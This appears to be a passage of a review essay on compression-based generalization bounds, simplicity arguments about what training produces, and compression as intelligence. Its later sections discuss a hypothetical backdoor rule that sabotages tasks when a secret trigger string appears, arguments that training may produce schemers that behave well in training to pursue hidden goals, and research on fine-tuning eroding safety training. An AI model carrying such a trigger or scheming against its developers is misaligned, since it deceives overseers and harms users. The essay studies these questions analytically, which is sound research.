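Realistic networks have far more weights than training examples, and for a long time these formulas gave vacuous results for them. Zhou, Veitch and colleagues (2018), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale*, obtained the first informative bound for ImageNet, which has about 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories. They deleted two thirds of a small network's weights, rounded the rest to a short list of values, and allowed for noise. This reduced the network's effective size from 5.93 MiB to 350 KiB. The square-root formula would still have allowed a gap of about 0.9, so they used a tighter version of PAC-Bayes, which guarantees an error below 96.5%, compared with 99.9% for guessing. This guarantee is very loose, since the network's error on its training data was 35%.

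Zhou and colleagues also proved, in the other direction, that if a training method tends to overfit, the classifiers it produces can't all have short descriptions. Their errors help to distinguish training examples from new ones, so the classifiers must store information about the training set.

Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*, compressed networks during training. They started from random weights and let training change those weights only along a limited number of random directions. A random seed reproduces the starting weights and the directions, so a description of the trained network needs little more than the distance moved along each direction. A classifier of handwritten digits took up 0.38 KB and had a guaranteed error below 11.6%. When they shuffled the labels of another dataset, networks that fitted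 it no longer compressed, and the upper bound on their error rose to 100%.

They could lower their bound for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, from 58.2% to 16.6% by using part of the data to choose the prior. But they argue convincingly that this explains little, because nearly all the learning then happens while the prior is being chosen, and the remaining data only test the result.

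Language models add two difficulties. The loss on a token has no upper limit, because a model can give the correct token a probability near zero. Neighbouring tokens are also not independent. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) caps the loss by mixing the model's predictions with a small amount of random guessing, a technique called smoothing. To get independent examples, it treats each document, rather than each token, as one example.

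That leaves relatively few examples, so the model's description has to be tiny. Their compressed GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, had a guaranteed loss of at most 12.12 bits per token, compared with 15.62 for guessing. The same calculation for an ordinary GPT-2 gave a vacuous 70.76. But the compressed model was much worse than the ordinary one on new text, with a loss of 10.53 bits per token compared with 4.35, and its writing was often ungrammatical.

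*Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues, 2024) treats each token as a data point, using an extension of Hoeffding's inequality that allows each token to depend on earlier ones. At 2 bits per parameter, Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters takes about 14 billion bits, which is small enough for a meaningful bound with 1.2 trillion tokens of text. Models compressed this way still write well. However, the bound applies only to the contexts in that text. It limits the average loss if someone kept each context and drew its next token again.

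| Source | Model | Guaranteed limit | Guessing | What the guarantee covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | ImageNet classifier | 96.5% error | 99.9% | Compressed network with noisy weights |
| Lotfi and colleagues, 2022 | ImageNet classifier | 93.5% error | 99.9% | Compressed network |
| Lotfi and colleagues, 2022 | CIFAR-10 classifier | 58.2% error | 90% | Compressed network |
| Lotfi and colleagues, 2023 | GPT-2, 124 million parameters | 12.12 bits per token | 15.62 | Compressed and smoothed model |
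| Lotfi and colleagues, 2024 | Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 4.28 bits per token | 14.97 | 2-bit smoothed model, sampled contexts only |
| Lotfi and colleagues, 2024 | Llama 2, 70 billion parameters | 6.39 bits per token | 14.97 | 2-bit smoothed model, sampled contexts only |

The largest Llama 2 model predicts text best but has the weakest guarantee in its family, because its description is longer and the amount of text is the same. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) studies models trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, so larger models get more data. Its inequality gives a tighter bound on the gap between training loss and loss on new text when the loss varies little from token to token. In a worked example with 3 bits per parameter, the gap is at most about 1.8 nats per token, on top of a training loss of about 2 nats,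 whereas guessing would give a loss of 11 nats.

They then tested Pythia, a family of open language models, rounded to 4 bits per parameter. The guarantee improved with model size, because the larger models' losses varied less and rounding reduced their accuracy less. They left out the largest model, with 12 billion parameters, because rounding degraded it too much. This guarantee also covers only the rounded and smoothed model, in contexts from the training data.

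None of these bounds covers the original network. Lotfi and colleagues left open in 2022 whether a compressed model's performance can bound the original's. Developers could avoid the problem by deploying the compressed model, and many do deploy models with rounded weights. The smoothing, however, is done only for the proof.

Yang, Shi and colleagues try to measure the complexity of the trained network itself, using the prequential code. They define the regret as the length of that code minus the number of bits the finished network would need to encode the same labels (90 bits for layer A and 270 for layer B in the earlier probing example). They prove that for a network that fits its training data almost perfectly, the expected regret is an upper bound on the description length of the trained weights under the distribution of weights that the training method produces. That description length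 gives a generalization bound.

On CIFAR-10 and the similar CIFAR-100, the regret correlated with the generalization error at above 0.9. The regret is therefore a promising way to compare training runs without extra data, but a high correlation does not guarantee how well any one network will generalize.

If extra data are available, an ordinary test set gives a much tighter guarantee. The test examples play no part in choosing the model, so Hoeffding's inequality applies directly and the bound does not depend on K. With 10,000 test examples and δ = 1%, the true error is at most 1.5 percentage points above the test error, however large the model is. This bound also applies to the original network. Compression bounds are therefore more useful for explaining why networks generalize than for certifying a particular one.

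### Information about the training set

The Occam bound charges for every bit of a model's description, even bits that are unrelated to the data. But a model can overfit only to the extent that it depends on its particular training set. Xu and Raginsky (2017), in *Information-theoretic analysis of generalization capability of learning algorithms*, measure this dependence as the mutual information between the training set S and the learned weights W. For errors between 0 and 1,

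|average gap| ≤ √[I(S; W) / (2n)]

with I(S; W) in nats. The average is over possible training sets, so this bound doesn't certify a single training run. I(S; W) cannot exceed the entropy of W, which cannot exceed the average code length, so a short code still implies a small average gap. Yang, Shi and colleagues use the same chain of inequalities to limit the extra term that Kawaguchi and colleagues added to the information bottleneck.

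However, I(S; W) can be infinite even for a method that generalizes, such as one that outputs the average of n continuous measurements.

Steinke and Zakynthinou (2020) fix this in *Reasoning About Generalization via Conditional Mutual Information* with a thought experiment in which a coin toss decides which example from each of n pairs goes into the training set. Their measure, conditional mutual information (CMI), is the information that the trained model reveals about the tosses to someone who can see all the pairs. Each toss carries 1 bit, so CMI is at most n bits. The average gap is at most √(2 × CMI / n), with CMI in nats. If a model reveals 1,000 of its 1 million training examples and nothing about the others, CMI is 1,000 bits, or 693 nats, and the average gap is at most about 0.037.

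Even this version cannot explain every case of good generalization. *Limitations of Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Gradient Descent Methods* (Haghifam, Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues, 2022) studies stochastic convex optimization, a class of problems in which every local minimum of the loss is a global minimum. It proves that mutual information bounds, their conditional versions and PAC-Bayes bounds all fail to establish the best achievable worst-case rates for gradient descent.

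*Information Complexity of Stochastic Convex Optimization* (Attias, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2024) gives one reason. For some problems of this kind, any method that comes within ε of the lowest possible loss must have a CMI at least on the order of 1/ε². About 1/ε² examples are enough to learn such problems, so with that many examples the CMI is proportional to n and the bound on the gap doesn't shrink. In specific cases, an adversary can identify a significant fraction of the training examples from the learned model. A model can therefore retain a lot of information about its training data and still generalize well. These are worst-case results for constructed problems and don't establish how much a language model has to memorize.

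### The objection to uniform bounds

A bound that holds for every model in a set at once is a uniform convergence bound, a standard tool of learning theory. In *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) constructed linear classifiers and neural networks for which this tool fails. They considered only classifiers that gradient descent produces, all with test error below some small ε. Even then, a two-sided uniform bound allows a gap between training and test error of more than 1 − ε, which is nearly the maximum.

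This can happen when each classifier is generally accurate on new data but fails on some dataset that was as likely to be drawn as its training set. A uniform bound has to allow for that combination of classifier and dataset, even though training would never produce it.

*On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) argues that uniform convergence can fail to explain why one algorithm generalizes on one distribution, even though a classification problem is learnable only if uniform convergence holds, because learnability concerns the problem as a whole. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) acknowledges that uniform convergence might work when training includes explicit regularization, such as a penalty on large weights.

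The informative bounds for compressed networks are a better reply, since they come from the same kind of argument and apply to real data. They show that the failure isn't universal. But they apply to a simpler network that replaces the original, so the objection still holds for the network that developers trained.

### Average loss and safe behaviour

All these guarantees bound the average loss on data from the same source as the sample. An alignment guarantee would also require that the loss measure what matters and that deployment resemble the source of the data.

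The loss in the language-model bounds measures how well a model predicts text. Lotfi and colleagues found in 2024 that the chat versions of Llama 2 had weaker guarantees than the base models, because further training for dialogue had made them worse at predicting ordinary text. This result is not evidence that the chat versions are less safe. A different loss would help only if it measured the behavior we want. If human raters reward flattering falsehoods and the model learns to produce them, a small gap between training and test loss means that it will keep producing them in use.

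Even with a perfect loss, a model can have a low average loss and still behave dangerously in rare cases. Suppose a well-behaved model with a description of 1 million bits is given an extra rule, which takes 200 bits to describe, to sabotage the task if the prompt contains a certain 64-bit string. Suppose also that the string appears in one prompt in a billion.

- The chance that none of 10 million training prompts contains the string is 99%, in which case the training error is exactly the same with or without the rule.
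- The Occam bound on the gap is 0.186 in both cases, because 200 extra bits hardly affect it.
- The true average error rises by at most one in a billion.

The guarantee is correct, but the model misbehaves every time the string appears. That would happen about once in a billion ordinary prompts, but an attacker who knows the string can cause it as often as they like.

More generally, if a situation makes up a fraction p of the data, the error within it can be as high as the average error divided by p. Even with a guarantee of at most 7% errors overall, a model can fail every time in a situation that makes up less than 7% of the data.

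Collecting more data from the same source is impractical. A million-bit model that makes no training errors would need about 700 trillion examples to guarantee an error rate below one in a billion. A test set could be smaller, but it would still need 4.6 billion examples without a single error for 99% confidence. If the trigger never occurs in the source of the data, for example because it is a date in the future, no number of examples helps.

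Compressing a model by pruning or rounding might remove a rare rule while barely changing the model's average loss. The guarantee would then cover the harmless compressed copy, while the original would still contain the rule.

### What an extra assumption buys

Guaranteeing that a model will generalize beyond its training distribution requires an assumption about how the model works. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines one such assumption, that the model's answer depends only on the relevant part of its input.

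They first show why a short description doesn't guarantee generalization. Suppose the task is to recognize strings made of some number of 0s followed by the same number of 1s, and the training data contain all strings of up to four digits. The only positive examples are 01 and 0011. A rule that lists these two strings fits the data perfectly and may be shorter than a rule that compares the number of 0s and 1s, so the MDL principle could select the list, even though it wrongly rejects every longer string of the right form.

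The same problem can arise when a model solves a task in steps. An ordinary chain of thought keeps all the earlier work in context, including text irrelevant to the current step. A recursive model starts each subproblem in a fresh context and passes back only the answer. Yang, Li and colleagues prove that an ordinary model can imitate a recursive one with a description only a constant factor longer. The guarantees are therefore similar on data from the training distribution.

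Outside that distribution, they can differ completely. If the ordinary model fits the training data with a rule shorter than any that uses only the relevant context, that rule must depend on the surrounding text. The model then gets at least one subproblem right in training but wrong when it appears alone. A model that reads only the relevant context will still solve any subproblem it solved in training, whatever the surrounding text.

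In the experiments, small transformers evaluated arithmetic expressions modulo 10 after training on examples whose full working took up to 595 tokens. Within that limit, the recursive and ordinary models were both at least 99.6% accurate. When the working was 1.5 to 2 times as long as the limit, the recursive model was still 99.6% accurate, while the ordinary model fell to 14.2%, not much better than guessing. Beyond five times the limit, the recursive model was 76.4% accurate and the ordinary model 9.7%. The recursive model's accuracy fell because some of its individual contexts had also become longer than any in training.

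A similar restriction could rule out some triggers. If developers remove the date from everything a model reads, and nothing else in its input reveals the date, the model's behaviour cannot depend on the date. Unlike the bounds on average loss, this guarantee holds for every input, however rare. But it covers only information that developers know to remove. A general-purpose assistant also has to read the user's request, which could contain the trigger.

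## Simplicity arguments about what training produces

A training set rarely determines which model will result. Many networks fit the same examples but behave differently on new inputs, so the result depends on which of them the training method tends to find, a tendency called its inductive bias. Some alignment researchers think this bias amounts to favoring short descriptions. They argue that training will therefore probably produce a schemer, a model that behaves well in training in order to pursue other goals later. A schemer and an honest model can give identical answers throughout training, so neither a test score nor an Occam bound can distinguish them.

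### The argument from short goals

The alignment researcher Evan Hubinger set out this argument in a 2022 talk, *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, which has five main steps.

1. Training finds roughly the simplest model that fits the data, whatever path it takes to get there. A model is simple if the algorithm in its weights takes little code to write down.
2. Developers train in such varied and difficult environments that every remaining candidate understands exactly what they want and behaves perfectly. The data then give no reason to prefer one candidate to another.
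3. All the candidates need the same knowledge of the world and the same ability to plan, so they differ only in their goals.
4. An aligned model's goal has to match what the developers want in every detail, which takes a long description if they want something complicated. A schemer can have any long-term goal, such as making paperclips, because almost any such goal gives it a reason to behave well for now.
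5. If the developers want something complicated enough, the schemer therefore has the shorter description, and training finds it.

Hubinger also considers an aligned model that stores only a pointer to the developers' wishes, such as "do whatever this person wants". The pointer is shorter than a full description of those wishes, but Hubinger thinks it is hard to get exactly right. "Whatever this person says" and "whatever the head of the company says" will eventually conflict, and training has to correct the model each time it has the wrong pointer.

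Hubinger acknowledges that a preference for fast algorithms counts against schemers. A schemer needs extra computation to work out that behaving well serves its real goal. But Hubinger doubts that developers can rely on this preference. In an experiment with translation models, the smallest networks that fitted the training data performed worst on new data.

Hubinger describes the size of the problem as the number of bits by which developers are "underwater". At 10 bits, a schemer would be about 1,000 times as likely as an aligned model, and fairly modest changes to training might make up the difference. At 10,000 bits, developers might have to redesign training altogether. Hubinger doesn't know which figure is closer.

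The fourth step seems the weakest, because it conflicts with the third. A schemer can't imitate an aligned model without a detailed understanding of what the developers want, so all the candidates already have that understanding. An aligned model's goal can therefore point to it instead of describing it again. If a network has 2^20 concepts (about a million), a 20-bit pointer can pick out any of them. The schemer's goal then saves at most 20 bits, however complicated the developers' wishes are.

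Whether 20 bits is a lot depends on why simplicity matters. If training finds a model with probability proportional to 2^−length, a 20-bit advantage makes the schemer about a million times as likely. If a short goal helps only by leaving more of the network free for other work, 20 bits is negligible in a network with billions of parameters. Hubinger's argument depends on something like the first assumption.

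### Counting goals

A related argument doesn't use description length. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) gives its general form, which is that if a space contains many more Xs than Ys, and there is no strong reason to expect a Y, an X is much more likely. Joe Carlsmith applied this to scheming in a 2023 report, which Belrose and Pope quote in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024). The argument is that a model that doesn't scheme needs a fairly specific goal to score well in training, whereas a huge variety of goals could lead a model to scheme and score well. More of the high-scoring models are therefore schemers, so other things equal, we should expect training to produce one.

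Carlsmith gives more weight to a looser version, the "hazy" counting argument. Since there seem to be many ways for a model to become a schemer, the possibility deserves serious weight unless someone can explain why training would avoid it.

Counting and description length can give the same answer. Suppose 1,024 of the network's 2^20 concepts would work as a schemer's goal and one would work as the aligned goal. A random 20-bit pointer is then 1,024 times as likely to produce a schemer. Specifying the aligned goal takes 20 bits, but specifying that the goal is one of the schemer's takes only 10, because the other 10 bits can be anything. A commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay calls the two arguments "two sides of the same coin", which is right as long as the count gives each goal the weight that its code length implies.

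### The comparison with overfitting

Belrose and Pope object that the same reasoning would show neural networks cannot generalize. Their example is a network that learns to add two four-digit numbers. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible answers, but the training set has 992 problems. The number of functions that get all 992 right has more than 430 million digits, and almost all of those functions are wrong on nearly every other problem. If training picked one of these functions at random, the network would fail on new problems, but in practice networks generalize.

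Networks can do well on the training data and badly on everything else. Belrose and Pope cite work by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who deliberately trained such networks. These bad networks had nearly perfect training accuracy but were less than 53% accurate on new data, where guessing gives 50%. Ordinary training reached 98.5%, even though its path through the space of possible weights passed close to many of the bad networks.

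Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, the rule that outcomes should get equal probability when there is no reason to favour any of them. Its results depend on how people divide up the outcomes. Treating "schemer" and "not a schemer" as the two options gives scheming a probability of 50%, while treating each possible goal as an option gives nearly 100%. They also doubt that a trained network has a separate part that stores its goal. If its behaviour comes from habits that different situations trigger, "goal" is only a label people apply to the behaviour afterwards, and counting possible goals reveals little. They put the chance that scheming emerges spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

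A uniform count of functions does fail, as the essay argues. But commenters on the essay reply that we should count weight settings instead, because far more of them implement simple functions than complicated ones. Addition is simple, so under this count we should expect the network to learn to add. A corrected counting argument is therefore consistent with networks generalizing, but its proponents have to show that schemers also occupy more of the weight space than non-schemers.

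Belrose and Pope's second parody is of the simplicity argument. An overfitted network could give the same answer to every problem outside the training set, which sounds simpler than adding correctly. This parody is less convincing than the first because the network would still have to store the training answers. Storing 992 of them takes about 14,000 bits, and a program for addition can be much shorter.

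The success of deep learning is also weaker evidence against scheming than it may seem. Training tends to find functions that continue the pattern in the data, but a schemer would also continue the pattern on any test that resembled its training. One commenter cites an experiment by Langosco and colleagues (2023), in which an AI player was meant to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand end of a video game level. It learned to run to the right instead. Moving the coin in a couple of per cent of the training levels fixed the problem, even though countless strange rules would also have fitted the new data. Simplicity can therefore favour the intended goal. But this player was far too limited to scheme, so its wrong goal affected its behaviour in training, and training could correct it.

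To justify a figure like 0.1%, Belrose and Pope would need evidence that training disfavours schemers in particular. They briefly give some reasons. For example, networks tend to learn functions whose output changes little when the input changes little, whereas a schemer has to change its behaviour abruptly when a subtle cue suggests it could escape. This is a reasonable point, but language models already learn to respond very differently to an instruction when someone adds the word "not", so it does not seem strong enough to support such a low number.

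### A short description in which language?

The length of the code for an algorithm depends on the programming language. For any two general-purpose languages A and B, someone can write a translator, a program in B that runs programs written in A. The Kolmogorov complexity of anything in the two languages therefore satisfies

K_B(x) ≤ K_A(x) + c

where c is the length of the translator, which is the same for every x. For a description as short as a goal, c can decide the result.

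Suppose that a translator takes 10,000 bits in each direction, and that the two goals have these lengths.

| Goal | Language A | Language B |
|---|---|---|
| Make as many paperclips as possible, for ever | 1,000 bits | 3,000 bits |
| Do what the developers want | 1,500 bits | 20 bits |

In language A, the paperclip goal is 500 bits shorter than the goal the developers want. If probability is proportional to 2^−length, that makes it about 10^150 times as likely. Language B has a built-in term for what the developers want, so the paperclip goal is 2,980 bits longer and far less likely. Neither goal's length has changed by more than 10,000 bits, so the inequality allows both rankings. The ranking is certain to stay the same in both languages only if the lengths differ by more than 20,000 bits in one of them.

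A good reply is that training itself fixes the language. Developers choose a network's architecture and the distribution of its random starting weights, and these choices give every function f a probability P(f), the chance that random weights implement it. If −log₂ P(f) is used as the code length, nobody can pick a language to suit their conclusion. Hubinger cites experiments in which Mingard and colleagues compared gradient descent with drawing random weights until some fitted the data. The two methods found any given solution with fairly similar probability. If this also holds for large models, P(f) is roughly the prior required for the argument.

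This reply clarifies the first step of Hubinger's argument but makes the fourth harder to defend. "Make paperclips" is short in English, but P(f) depends on how much of the weight space produces a capable planner with that goal, compared with one that has the developers' goals, and nobody has measured either volume. Belrose and Pope similarly argue that if "simple" just means "likely under training", an intuition that a goal is simple is no evidence that training will produce it.

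### What random networks compute

Valle-Pérez and colleagues estimated P(f) for a very small network in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018). The network has seven yes-or-no inputs, two hidden layers of 40 ReLU neurons each, and one yes-or-no output. The inputs have 128 possible combinations, so each function can be written as a string of 128 bits, one for each combination's output. There are 2^128 such functions, or about 3 × 10^38, and the network can express almost all of them.

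They repeatedly gave the network random weights and recorded which function it computed. They measured complexity with the Lempel-Ziv method, which is related to the one in gzip and gives repetitive strings a low value. Every function that appeared frequently had low complexity. If all functions had been equally likely, even one repeat would have been extremely improbable. The probability P(f) of getting a function f fitted an upper limit that falls exponentially as its complexity rises. Under this limit, complex functions can't be common, but simple ones may still be rare. When they trained the network on functions of different complexity, it made more errors on new inputs for the more complex functions.

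The choice of complexity measure might have created this pattern. Mingard and colleagues consider that worry in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) and review several other kinds of evidence. For example, networks favour functions whose output is insensitive to small changes in the input. Calculations for a perceptron, a network with a single neuron, show an exponential bias towards functions that give the same answer to nearly every input. All the evidence on yes-or-no functions points towards a bias for simplicity. But the bias can break down with some activation functions and settings that developers don't normally use.

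These functions are very different from goals in a language model. A table of 128 answers describes each of them completely, and none involves planning or any knowledge of training. The measure of complexity also differs from Hubinger's. A short program can produce a long string with no obvious repetition, such as the binary digits of π, and that string has high Lempel-Ziv complexity. Hubinger's schemer similarly has a compact goal and planner that produce complicated behaviour. Evidence that networks favour repetitive outputs doesn't establish that they favour short programs with complicated outputs.

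Training may not always converge on one solution. Hubinger mentions a study that fine-tuned BERT many times on the same data and got models that sometimes generalized in completely different ways. Hubinger leans slightly towards the view that the path of training matters little, but has a separate argument for scheming if it does matter. In that case, extending a model's existing goal into the distant future might be an easy change that immediately improves its score. This argument depends on the order in which a model learns things, so evidence of a bias towards simple functions would neither support nor refute it.

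### The local learning coefficient

Large networks compute far too many functions for anyone to estimate P(f) by drawing random weights. Singular learning theory, a branch of statistics for models in which many settings of the weights give the same predictions, suggests a local alternative. Take a trained network, allow its loss to rise by up to ε, and let V(ε) be the volume of nearby weight settings that stay within this limit. As ε shrinks, the volume follows

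V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ

apart from a logarithmic factor. The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient (LLC). When it is low, the volume shrinks slowly, so it takes fewer bits to specify the weights accurately enough.

For example, if a network has two weights and its loss rises by w₁² + w₂², the acceptable weights form a disc with area πε. Cutting ε to a quarter cuts the area to a quarter, so locating the disc takes 2 more bits, and λ is 1. If the second weight has no effect on the loss, the acceptable weights form a strip whose width is proportional to √ε. Cutting ε to a quarter then halves the width, so locating the strip takes 1 more bit, and λ is 1/2. In a model where every weight has a separate effect on the loss, λ is half the number of weights. In neural networks it can be much lower.

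*Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) turns this into a two-part code that gives a short codeword to any hypothesis that takes up a large volume of weights. If the n examples are independent and come from a source that the network can represent exactly, the code is longer than the ideal one by about λ log n. For 1 billion examples and a model with 1 million weights, a λ of 500,000 adds about 15 million bits, while a λ of 50,000 adds about 1.5 million. The code depends on the architecture and not on an arbitrary programming language.

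They tested the connection on Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. They rounded each model's weights to fewer and fewer possible values until the loss had risen by 0.5, then compared the number of values at that point with an estimate of the LLC. Models with a higher estimated LLC were harder to compress. The relationship was nearly linear over a large range of training checkpoints, with an R² of 0.98, although they left some checkpoints out of the fit. They caution that the estimates are sensitive to the estimator's settings and probably differ from the true values.

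This is good evidence that the estimated LLC measures something real in language models, but not that training favours simple models. The LLC of the Pythia models rose during training, so the later checkpoints were harder to compress, presumably because they had learned more. Testing the argument about scheming would require comparing the LLCs of an aligned model and a schemer with the same architecture and training loss. A tolerance of 0.5 would be much too coarse for that comparison, because it allows perplexity to rise by 65% if the loss is in nats.

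### A compression theory of fragile safety training

Another argument uses compression to explain why safety training is easy to undo. Earlier studies found that a small amount of further training, even on harmless data, can weaken a model's safeguards. In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) attribute this to "elasticity", a model's tendency to return to the behaviour it learned in pretraining.

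Their theorem treats the model as a program that compresses three datasets together: a large pretraining dataset D₁, a small alignment dataset D₂ and an even smaller new dataset D₃.

- Each dataset is a tree of binary tokens, and the model can represent the tree only down to a certain depth, which increases with the model's size.
- The model gives each branch a probability equal to its share of the combined data.
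- The three datasets are independent, and the probabilities of their branches follow the same Pareto distribution, in which a few branches are much more likely than the rest.

According to the theorem, as D₃ grows, the compression score of the alignment data changes about k times as fast as that of the pretraining data, where k is the size of D₁ divided by the size of D₂. If there is 1,000 times as much pretraining data as alignment data, the alignment score changes about 1,000 times as fast. Ji and colleagues conclude that further training damages alignment far more than it damages what the model learned in pretraining.

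The factor of k is correct, but the direction of the change is a problem. The score is a constant minus the code length, so a higher score means better compression, although Ji and colleagues describe a lower score as better. According to the theorem, the scores for the pretraining data and the alignment data both rise. The pretraining score rises only because they leave out a term as large as the ones they keep, and it falls when that term is included. The alignment score does rise, so the new data make the alignment data slightly easier to compress, which is the opposite of undoing alignment.

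For example, suppose 1,000 pretraining replies include 10 refusals, and 10 alignment replies include 9. Refusals make up 19 of the 1,010 replies, or 1.88%. Adding two unrelated replies, one of which is a refusal, raises the share to 20 out of 1,012, or 1.98%. Refusals were so rare in the pretraining data that adding replies from almost any other source makes them more common.

The example also illustrates a more basic problem, which is that the theorem leaves out the order of training and so can't describe how later training undoes earlier training. A model trained on this mixture would refuse about 2% of the time, as if its safety training had hardly happened. But developers train on the alignment data after pretraining, and those data have much more influence than their share of the total would suggest. Ji and colleagues mention a different limitation, that the Pareto assumption needs more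 empirical support.

Their experiments do follow the usual order. In one set, they fine-tuned models on 1,000 to 10,000 positive examples and then on 100 to 2,000 negative ones. The examples were either favourable and unfavourable film reviews or safe and unsafe replies. Models with more positive training scored higher at first, but after a few negative examples their scores dropped faster and ended up lower than those of models with less positive training. The decline then slowed. The initial drop was faster in larger models and in models with more pretraining.

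In another experiment, Ji and colleagues compared checkpoints from the same fine-tuning run. They trained later checkpoints on the answers of earlier ones, and earlier checkpoints on the answers of later ones. Training later checkpoints on earlier answers gave a lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, by between 0.0002 and 0.096. They take this as evidence that models resist alignment. But the loss includes the entropy of the answers, so it could be lower because the earlier checkpoints gave more predictable answers.

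None of these experiments depends on the theorem, and the theorem doesn't predict the main results. In the proof, each new example changes the alignment score by an amount proportional to 1/|D₁|, where |D₁| is the size of the pretraining dataset. More pretraining should therefore make the alignment score more stable, and the amount of alignment data should make almost no difference. In the experiments, the initial drop was faster with more pretraining data and with more alignment data.

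Much of the drop can be explained more simply, because the negative examples directly teach the model to do the opposite of what it had just learned. Ji and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they put the negative examples first and the positive ones second, so it isn't specific to safety. Relearning doesn't explain why the models with the most positive training ended up lowest, and that result deserves further study. Researchers could test for a pull towards pretraining by fine-tuning aligned models on data unrelated to either behaviour, which is the case the theorem describes, and checking whether they drift back to how they behaved before alignment.

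## Whether compression is intelligence

Some researchers use compression to measure how capable a model is, whereas simplicity arguments use description length to predict which model training will produce. *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026) recounts that in 1999 Mahoney proposed text compression as a test of intelligence, and that the Hutter Prize, which began in 2006, rewards people for compressing Wikipedia text.

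"Compression is intelligence" can mean that ideal prediction would be enough for ideal intelligence, that better compressors are more capable in practice, or that intelligence and compression are the same thing. A theorem can support the first claim, but the second requires measurements on real models, and the third requires a definition of intelligence.

### Ideal prediction

Ray Solomonoff described an ideal predictor in 1964. Solomonoff induction combines the predictions of every predictor that anyone could program. A predictor q with a program of ℓ(q) bits gets a weight of 2^(−ℓ(q)), so the combination gives a sequence x the probability

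S(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)) q(x)

This sum is at least as large as any one of its terms. Taking logarithms, as Delétang and colleagues do, gives

−log₂ S(x) ≤ −log₂ q(x) + ℓ(q)

The left side is the number of bits that Solomonoff's predictor uses to encode x. However long x is, this exceeds the number any other predictor uses by at most the length of that predictor's program. For example, if the best weather forecaster is a program of 1 million bits, Solomonoff's predictor averages at most 0.001 extra bits per observation over a billion observations, even though it has no information about weather built in.

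No computer can run this predictor, because the sum covers every possible program and no general method can determine which programs will finish. The weights also depend on the programming language.

A predictor only predicts, so a theory of intelligent action needs something more. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, define intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". At each step, the agent takes an action and receives an observation and a reward. Let V(π, μ) be the total reward that agent π can expect in environment μ, which never exceeds 1. Their measure is

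Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

where the sum covers every computable environment. An environment that takes 10 bits to describe counts 1,024 times as much as one that takes 20.

The reward is there because an agent has to find out what its goal is. Building the goal in would limit each agent to one goal, and explaining it in words would exclude agents without language.

AIXI, Hutter's theoretical ideal agent, combines prediction and reward. It gives possible environments less weight the longer their programs are, rules out any that contradict its observations, and takes the action with the highest expected total reward. AIXI is uncomputable for the same reason as Solomonoff's predictor. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) acknowledges that Υ is computable only in the limit, which makes it hard to turn into a practical test.

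Legg and Hutter justify the weights by Occam's razor. Someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 in an intelligence test should answer 10, although the polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 fits the same numbers and gives 58. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses the link between intelligence and performance in many environments but rejects this appeal to simplicity. The objection seems stronger against Υ than against Solomonoff's bound, which holds for any computable source and only allows more extra bits when the source is complex. Υ relies on the weights throughout, so an agent that fails in very simple environments gets a low score even if it excels in the complicated ones where people live.

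One of Legg and Hutter's examples also shows why prediction alone is not enough. A player guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed, and wins if the guess is right. With fair coins, the best guess is one head, which wins half the time. If wrong guesses win instead, the best guess is zero or two, which wins three quarters of the time. A perfect predictor of the coins gives the same probabilities in both games, so those probabilities alone don't determine what to guess.

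Ideal prediction would therefore produce ideal intelligence only if combined with a goal and unlimited computation for planning. AIXI maximizes whatever reward it receives, and the theory does not determine whether that reward matches what its developers want.

### Better compressors and more capable models

Delétang and colleagues tested real compressors on a gigabyte each of Wikipedia text, greyscale image patches and recorded speech. PNG and FLAC are standard formats for images and audio. The small transformer was trained only on Wikipedia. Chinchilla is a DeepMind language model from 2022 with 70 billion parameters. The table gives the compressed size as a percentage of the original.

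| Compressor | Text | Images | Speech | Text, counting the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gzip | 32.3% | 70.7% | 36.4% | 32.3% |
| PNG | 42.9% | 58.5% | 32.2% | 42.9% |
| FLAC | 89.5% | 61.9% | 30.9% | 89.5% |
| Transformer, 3.2 million parameters | 17.0% | 215.8% | 228.2% | 17.7% |
| Chinchilla, 70 billion parameters | 8.3% | 48.0% | 21.0% | 14,008.3% |

"Language Modeling Is Compression" reports that Chinchilla, though trained mainly on text, compresses images better than PNG and speech better than FLAC. (The abstract gives compressed sizes of 43.4% and 16.4% of the original, lower than the figures in the body.) A small transformer tested in the same paper more than doubles the size of both. This is some evidence that compression tracks general ability, because Chinchilla has to pick up the patterns in images and sound from the data it is compressing.

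As with Llama 2, counting the weights reverses the ranking. Chinchilla's weights take up 140 gigabytes, and it saves 24 percentage points more than gzip, so it would have to compress about 580 gigabytes of similar text before it came out ahead. Gzip is still not the more capable system, so the practical claim is about how well a model predicts, with its weights left out. But if the weights aren't counted, a model that had memorized the test file would appear to compress it very well.

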